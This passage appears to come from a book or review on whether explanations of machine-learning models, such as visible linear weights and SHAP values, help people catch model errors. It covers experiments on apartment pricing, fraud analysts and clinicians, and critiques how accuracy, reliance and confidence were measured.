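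Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed half of the participants a red message above each strange apartment, warning them of "an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and asking them to take this into account.

| Group | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
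| Weights visible, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

This experiment used the signed difference, so only estimates below the model's price counted as corrections. Without the message, people who saw weights again corrected less, by 110,000 dollars on each apartment ($d = 0.37$ and 0.35). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who saw weights gives a higher price than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 60 per cent of the time.

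The message lowered both groups' estimates, and the difference between them was no longer significant for either apartment. It disappeared for the larger apartment and fell from 110,000 to 50,000 dollars ($p = 0.10$) for the smaller one. The paper does not test whether the difference shrank, and the loss of significance alone does not show that it did. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it shrank by about 2.6 standard errors for the larger apartment, which is unlikely to be chance, but by only about 1.4 for the smaller one, which could easily be chance.

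Besides drawing attention to the apartment, the message named the two features that did not fit and asked people to act on them, so some may have lowered their estimates because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Nobody saw the message on an ordinary apartment, where it would have been a false alarm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but it would also flag many cases that the first model prices correctly. A fair test would include these false alarms, to see whether people start to override good predictions or learn to ignore the message.

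### Anchoring or information overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons why seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting it. One is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's price stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimates. Those who saw the two weights could guess well, so they had a high number in front of them when the model overpriced an apartment. People without weights often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, and having that lower number in view may have helped them correct the model.

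The other proposed reason is information overload, by which the researchers mean too many demands on visual attention rather than too much to hold in memory. A screen full of weights may have kept people from noticing that the apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom.

The third experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed both conditions. People saw their own first estimate instead of a guess at the model's price, and they had already studied every apartment with no weights on the screen. The practice round was also shorter and did not include the model.

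The fourth experiment is more informative about anchoring because participants didn't guess the model's price, so they couldn't anchor on that guess. The harm from visible weights barely changed. With the two-feature model and the three-bathroom apartment, the gap between visible and hidden weights was 120,000 dollars in the first experiment and 110,000 in the fourth. The experiments also differed in other details, but this suggests that anchoring on the guess contributed little to the harm.

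In the first two experiments, every group with a model priced the odd apartments higher on average than people without one, and for the real apartment this took them further from the actual price. Anchoring on the model's price explains why a bad prediction misleads people, but not why showing the model's weights makes this worse, since all the groups with a model saw nearly the same price.

The evidence for overload is mixed. The message helped people with visible weights most, as expected if they had overlooked the layout. On ordinary apartments in each of the first two experiments, the group with eight visible weights was also worst at guessing the model's prices, followed the model least and gave the least accurate estimates. The researchers noticed this after the fact and mention another possible cause. The eight-feature model lowers the price for each additional room to balance its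 other weights, and participants may have taken this for a mistake.

But in both experiments, the group that saw eight weights corrected the three-bathroom apartment more than the group that saw two, by 100,000 dollars in New York prices and 10,000 in the scaled-down ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if too much detail stops people from noticing a strange apartment. The fourth experiment could have tested that explanation directly, but the researchers used only the two-feature model because the number of features had not seemed to have a strong effect on correction. According to the appendix, however, it had a significant effect in the third experiment on both odd apartments ($p = 0.001$ for each).

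A third explanation, which the researchers do not test, is that participants learned the model's weights and came to believe them. This fits most of the results, and the small trial showed that people do learn a visible model's weights and use them. Someone who has practised with a model that values a bathroom at 350,000 dollars may come to believe that a bathroom is worth that much, and then find 1.5 million reasonable for an apartment with three. This would explain why showing two weights, which are easier to learn, did more harm than showing eight, and why some people went above the model's price. It would also explain the third experiment, in which participants had formed their own opinion of each apartment before they saw any weights. The message would still work, because it gives people a reason to depart from the rule they have learned.

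A study could separate these explanations by showing people an equally crowded screen that reveals nothing about the weights, such as a table of the model's past prices. This screen should do as much harm as showing the weights if overload is the cause, and much less if people are learning the weights. Satisficing would be harder to rule out, since people may study an apartment less carefully whenever they see something that looks like a justification.

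### What a lower price shows

In every experiment except the third, participants rated how confident they were that the model had got each price right or wrong. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured detection and correction by whether participants gave lower estimates, not by these ratings. They acknowledge that a lower estimate does not show whether people understood what had gone wrong, and they did not interview participants or ask them to think aloud.

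The averages also do not show how many people caught the error. If everyone who noticed the three bathrooms took 500,000 dollars off the price and everyone else accepted 1.5 million, the estimates in the fourth experiment would mean that 14 per cent of people with visible weights noticed, compared with 36 per cent of people without them and 46 per cent of people who saw the message. But the same averages could arise if nearly everyone noticed and people with visible weights were more reluctant to change the price. A designer would need to know which explanation is right, because a message about the layout helps only people who have not noticed it.

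The model made the same kind of mistake on all the odd apartments, adding too much for a feature that was unusually high. The first three experiments used two such apartments, and the fourth reused one of them and added another with three bathrooms. The results therefore show only that visible weights made this kind of mistake harder to correct. Visible weights might have had a different effect on another kind of mistake. If the model had added $350,000 for each mile from the subway, for example, the weight would have looked absurd, and people who could see it might have objected sooner than people who could not.

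Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did find the fault by looking at the weights. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the invented apartments around that. But they were looking for a way to make the model fail and had as much time as they liked, much like the team that went through the pneumonia graphs. Their participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee. So the experiments are evidence against showing weights to people while they decide individual cases, but not against letting someone inspect the weights beforehand.

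The participants were also lay people using a linear model for the first time. An estate agent would probably notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms whatever else was on the screen. But a hospital model may have dozens of terms, and an unusual patient may be much harder to spot than an unusual apartment.

The researchers recommend asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. The third experiment offers some support for getting people's estimates first, but the researchers did not test hiding the weights.

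### Explanation size and mental load

If overload is even part of the problem, the effort needed to understand an explanation should matter. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* using decision sets, which are models made of if-then rules. According to an earlier version of the work, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), they varied the length of the rules and of the whole explanation, how often the same variables appeared, and the number of new concepts and how they were presented. They used three tasks in two subject areas.

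The new concepts are called cognitive chunks, a term that *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) introduced for the basic units of an explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a forerunner of the study, gives an example about imaginary aliens. One line of the explanation defines "windy" to mean that the alien is checking the news or coughing, and later rules can use the word. This makes the explanation shorter, but the reader has to remember what "windy" means.

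Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that the number of chunks and the size of the model both affected how well people could predict its output. Lage and colleagues found that some kinds of complexity mattered more than others, and that this pattern held across tasks and subject areas. Shortening an explanation by inventing new terms may therefore not make it easier to use.

For GAMs, the cognitive load comes mainly from the curves. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) describe a full GAM as more accurate than a sparse linear model but harder to read. Their method, Cognitive-GAM (COGAM), aims to keep most of the full GAM's accuracy while taking less effort to read. They estimated that effort by counting the visual chunks in a chart and calibrating the count against the time people took to read it.

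They then compared COGAM with sparse linear models and ordinary GAMs in a controlled user study. According to *Human-centred explainable AI*, an NUS Computing article from the researchers' own university, they measured how hard an explanation was to read, how well people remembered it, and how well they could apply it to new cases, and COGAM reduced cognitive load. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, presented at a conference in 2025, describes a 57-person study of properties of single curves, such as the number of peaks and troughs.

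This research can help design displays that people understand, but it does not show that people using them will catch more errors. Part of the cognitive load of a shape plot may come from the feature that reveals a fault. For example, a method that simplified the census model's age curve could hide the spike at 38.

The apartment experiments give a more direct reason for caution. By the usual standards, the two-feature model with visible weights had the best display of the four, because it was short and people could predict its output far better than that of any other version. But its users also gave the highest average price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

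## Fraud analysts, alert reviewers and doctors deciding with SHAP

The lay people who overruled a linear model's apartment prices had no experience pricing apartments. Banks and hospitals employ people who judge cases every day, often with a complex model's score and a short list of SHAP values on screen. Unlike the clinicians who reviewed whole GAMs, these workers can't repair the model. They can only accept or overrule its prediction for the customer or patient in front of them.

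### Checking alerts

When a bank's model flags something as suspicious, someone has to judge whether the alarm is false. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people do this. Van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank, but most of the 159 participants were students.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course judged cases from the census income data. A random forest with five features had predicted that the person in each case was a high earner, and some of its predictions were wrong. For each of ten people, participants saw the features and the model's confidence score, and said whether the person really was a high earner. They then saw the same person with SHAP values and could change their answer.

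Participants were right 59 per cent of the time before seeing SHAP values and 61 per cent afterwards. The difference was not significant, and a further test showed that it was very unlikely to exceed five percentage points in either direction, which is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone. But participants had all committed to an answer before they saw the SHAP values, and reluctance to change it may have hidden some of the benefit. With only five features, there was also little for an explanation to point out.

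The second experiment dealt with both problems. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate students in computing or data science, judged a 13-feature model of school mathematics results. Each participant saw one set of pupils with SHAP and another without, with all the information on the screen from the start. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but this estimate is much less precise. For an explanation that neither matched nor contradicted people's intuitions, the 95 per cent interval for SHAP's effect runs from half the odds of a correct answer to 2.6 times the odds.

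SHAP changed what participants thought about, but their decisions were no better. For one pupil, two of 20 people without SHAP mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 11 of 29 people who saw a large SHAP value for absences.

One possible reason, based on the first group's written reflections, is that participants took a sensible explanation as evidence that the prediction was right and discounted the score if the explanation looked odd. This rule catches an error only when the explanation looks wrong. If a model wrongly predicts a high income for a married 45-year-old with a degree, the explanation looks sensible and makes the error more convincing. In the second experiment, participants tended to be less accurate on cases where the SHAP values matched human intuition ($p = 0.026$), as one would expect if the same cases fool people and models. However, this result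 did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.005 that Weerts and colleagues had set because they ran many tests.

### Three fraud analysts

Researchers at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, tested SHAP with professional fraud analysts. Feedzai's client, an online retailer, used a random forest to score each payment. The system automatically approved low-risk payments and declined high-risk ones, and sent most of the uncertain ones to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three of these analysts review real transactions whose outcomes the researchers already knew.

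The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the data and the model's score, and finally with an explanation of the score as well. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter produced the explanations. TreeInterpreter follows a case through the forest's trees and credits each feature with the changes in the score at the branches that split on it.

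| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

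The score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. But none of the explanations was significantly better than the score alone, and the drop in accuracy from data to score was significant only at the 10% level ($p = 0.08$).

Part of that drop also comes from the mix of cases. Jesus and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, but the percentages in the table are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 payments in the first stage and 104 among 196 in the second. The analysts approved most payments, so a batch with more fraud lowers their accuracy regardless of what they are shown. With fraudulent and legitimate payments weighted equally, the score lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points instead of 11.

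### The same analysts with a different design

A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai then repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using payments they had not seen. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that several features of the original experiment differed too much from the analysts' real work.

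They restored the real rate of fraud, which was 15 per cent among the payments that analysts reviewed. This makes accuracy a poor measure, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85 per cent of the time. They therefore calculated how much revenue the analysts' mistakes would lose. They assumed that a legitimate sale is worth its price plus three times as much in future business. Declining it loses half the price, because the customer may pay with another card, and a tenth of the future business. Approving a fraud costs three times the price. The share of revenue lost is then

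$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{legitimate sales declined} + 3 \times \text{frauds approved}}{4 \times \text{all legitimate sales}}$$

where each term is a total in dollars. A missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a declined sale of the same price.

The analysts could now pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work. The researchers assumed that the colleague would decide correctly but take ten minutes. They increased the sample from 200 or 300 payments per condition to 500, and asked about confidence in every condition. They also added two sham explanations, one listing features picked at random and one listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

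| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Passed to a senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
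| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations did not improve accuracy or revenue, and SHAP added 16 seconds to each decision.

The new revenue measure showed that the score's gain in accuracy was worth little, because analysts declined fewer legitimate payments but caught no more fraud. The added option to escalate payments to a senior explains much of the gain in speed. If the average times include the ten-minute penalty, as the method implies, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations. The larger sample made it easier to detect that explanations slowed analysts down.

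The sham explanations were the study's most useful addition. Analysts could tell that something was wrong with them, and rated the information on the screen as worse than when they had no explanation at all. They were harder to fool than most of the people who saw shuffled explanations in the 2020 survey. Yet they did about as well with the shams as with the real explanations, so the information specific to the real ones did not improve decisions. In an interview afterwards, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense and so reviewed faster. Another had checked each explanation against the data, which may be why reviews with the real explanations took so long.

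Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24 per cent of the time with the score alone, 27 per cent with SHAP and 36 per cent with LIME. If they had really been more certain with the explanations, they should have passed fewer payments to a senior colleague, but they did not.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues present the contrast as evidence that small design choices can reverse a study's conclusion. But applying the new fraud rate and the new measure to the 2021 figures does not reverse the first result, as the table shows, assuming that all payments have the same value.

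| 2021 results, recalculated for 15% fraud | Accuracy | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 77% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 72% | 13.8% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 79% | 11.5% |

The analysts still did worst with the score alone, and adding SHAP still seems to bring performance back up. In the 2021 experiment, analysts who had the score declined more legitimate payments and caught less fraud. In the 2022 experiment, they declined fewer legitimate payments and caught as much fraud as they had without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that a realistic fraud rate may have affected the analysts' judgement. The analysts had also had more practice by 2022, and the bad result in 2021 may have been partly chance, since it came from three people and 196 payments. So much changed at once that nobody can tell which of these mattered.

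Neither experiment shows that analysts decide better with SHAP than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier experiment, by Jesus and colleagues, found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain was not significant.

In the second experiment, the explanations may also have done harm. Analysts caught 49 per cent of fraud with the score alone, 38 per cent with SHAP, and less than 49 per cent with every other explanation, real or sham. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to the order of the conditions, which was the same for everybody. The analysts approved 72 per cent of payments at the start, when they had only the data, and 86 per cent near the end, when they were shown irrelevant details, so they may have become more lenient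 over time.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a later Feedzai experiment, randomized the order of the conditions. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. It compared screens showing Shapley values with the same screen without an explanation, and tested eight versions of the values that differ in how they fill in unknown features. The cases came from five data sets on risks such as fraud, credit and maternal health.

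No version made people more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that standard technical scores for explanations, such as how few features they concentrate on, did not predict which explanations people found clear or useful. They warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy could encourage automation bias, the habit of following a machine without enough scrutiny. That worry is reasonable, but more confident people do not necessarily accept the machine's output more often. In 2022, the analysts' confidence rose with no visible change in how often they sought help.

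### Accepting more advice or catching more errors

Even a clear gain in accuracy would not have shown that people caught more errors. Suppose a model advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is wrong in 20. Suppose also that, without an explanation, people accept 70 per cent of the correct advice and 50 per cent of the wrong advice. They get 56 cases right by accepting the advice and 10 by overruling it, or 66 in all.

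In this hypothetical example, one explanation makes all advice more persuasive, so people accept 15 percentage points more of it, whether it is right or wrong. The explanation in the last row of the table instead helps people tell good advice from bad.

| | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 10 | 66 | 10 |
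| More persuasive everywhere | 68 | 13 | 75 | 7 |
| Helps tell right from wrong | 60 | 8 | 72 | 12 |

People shown the persuasive explanation have the highest accuracy but catch the fewest model errors. If an experiment reported only accuracy, its readers would recommend this explanation even to a hospital that wanted doctors to check the model's predictions.

In general, if a share $q$ of the advice is wrong and people accept a share $a_r$ of the right advice and $a_w$ of the wrong advice, then

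$$\text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,a_r + q\,(1-a_w)$$

Raising both acceptance rates by $d$ changes accuracy by

$$(1-q)\,d - q\,d = (1-2q)\,d$$

This is positive for any model that is right more than half the time, but the number of errors caught falls by $qd$ per case. In the example, people overrule correct advice 12 fewer times and miss three more errors. That is worthwhile if missing an error is less than four times as harmful as overruling correct advice. This may be true of film recommendations, but it is less likely when the error sends a pneumonia patient home.

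To distinguish the two effects, researchers have to report how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how user studies measure reliance, lists 16 studies that used accuracy, eight that used the share of decisions agreeing with the AI, and seven that used how often people switched to its answer. All three measures can rise just because people accept more of the AI's advice. Weerts and colleagues could have reported both rates, since every alert in their experiments was either right or wrong, but they reported only overall accuracy. In the fraud experiments, the model gave a risk score without a recommendation, so there was no advice to accept or reject. The closest substitute is the share of fraud caught.

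*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites research on explanations more broadly. In some studies, explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and in others they reduced overreliance.

### Advice that is wrong on purpose

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people, recruited online, to judge whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, based on a table of grades, family background and finances. They controlled the accuracy of the AI's suggestions, which were right in 11 of 15 cases. Participants made a first choice, saw the suggestion and then made a final choice. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw which features mattered, as coloured highlights in the table, a bar chart or a text. The bar charts and texts used SHAP values.

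Across all groups, participants were right 65.5 per cent of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3 per cent after. Always following the AI would have scored about 73 per cent, so people and AI together did no better than the AI alone.

The accuracy figures don't show whether people could recognise the AI's errors. If people had deferred to the AI equally often whether it was right or wrong, they could have gained at most about 8 points, by deferring in every disagreement. The gain of nearly 7 points therefore means either that they deferred almost every time and caught hardly any of its errors, or that they deferred more readily when it was right, which would take some ability to recognise its errors.

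Participants often paid little attention to the explanations. In 45 per cent of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and explanation together. Spillner and colleagues also hid a test in one of the explanations, telling readers to choose the option that was plainly wrong and went against the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who got this test, 87 per cent missed it.

This does not prove that participants ignored explanations in general. The test was in the easiest case, and everyone who received it had already chosen the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on. Spillner and colleagues later decided that they had hidden the test too well. But in the rest of the study, participants also spent about 46 per cent less time on a suggestion that matched their first choice than on one that contradicted it. People therefore give an explanation the least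 attention when they agree with the AI, even though, when both are wrong, the explanation may be the only thing left that could reveal the error.

### Doctors

One of the best-known trials of SHAP with doctors cannot show whether the explanations helped. In 2018 Lundberg and others asked five anaesthesiologists to predict from recorded operations whether a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. The doctors predicted better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own judgement alone. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the doctors never saw the model's prediction without an explanation.

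A small Italian study has the opposite gap, since its figures include many wrong predictions but give no rate for predictions shown without an explanation. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten experienced clinicians in infectious diseases or emergency medicine used a model that recommended hospital or home care for patients with COVID-19. The researchers wanted to compare the clinicians' opinions of three kinds of explanation: SHAP, a small decision tree fitted around the patient, and a Bayesian network, a model that shows how its variables depend on each other.

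In a thesis on the same project, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed the model's advice 86 per cent of the time, although it classified only half of the cases correctly. If both figures describe the same decisions, the clinicians accepted at least 72 per cent of the wrong advice and caught at most 28 per cent of the errors. In every 100 decisions, at most 50 of the 86 recommendations they accepted could have been correct, so they accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

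That is a poor rate, but these clinicians might have accepted just as much wrong advice without explanations. The model was also right only half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than a coin toss. The cases were therefore probably harder than those it would usually be used on, and the clinicians had no obvious way of knowing this.

Doctors' opinions of an AI's explanations are a poor guide to how much those explanations influence them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors chose treatment for sepsis with help from an AI system. Afterwards, junior and intermediate doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.2 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors at 2.0. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed the AI's advice.

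*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) comes closest to showing how doctors deal with unsafe advice. The researchers gave physicians safe and unsafe recommendations in simulated cases and recorded where they looked. The physicians looked significantly more at the unsafe recommendations, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. But they did not look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe, even though explanations are supposed to help doctors decide whether to overrule a suspicious recommendation. They may have judged the advice against what they knew about the patient instead. In a later study of diagnosis from images, clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026).
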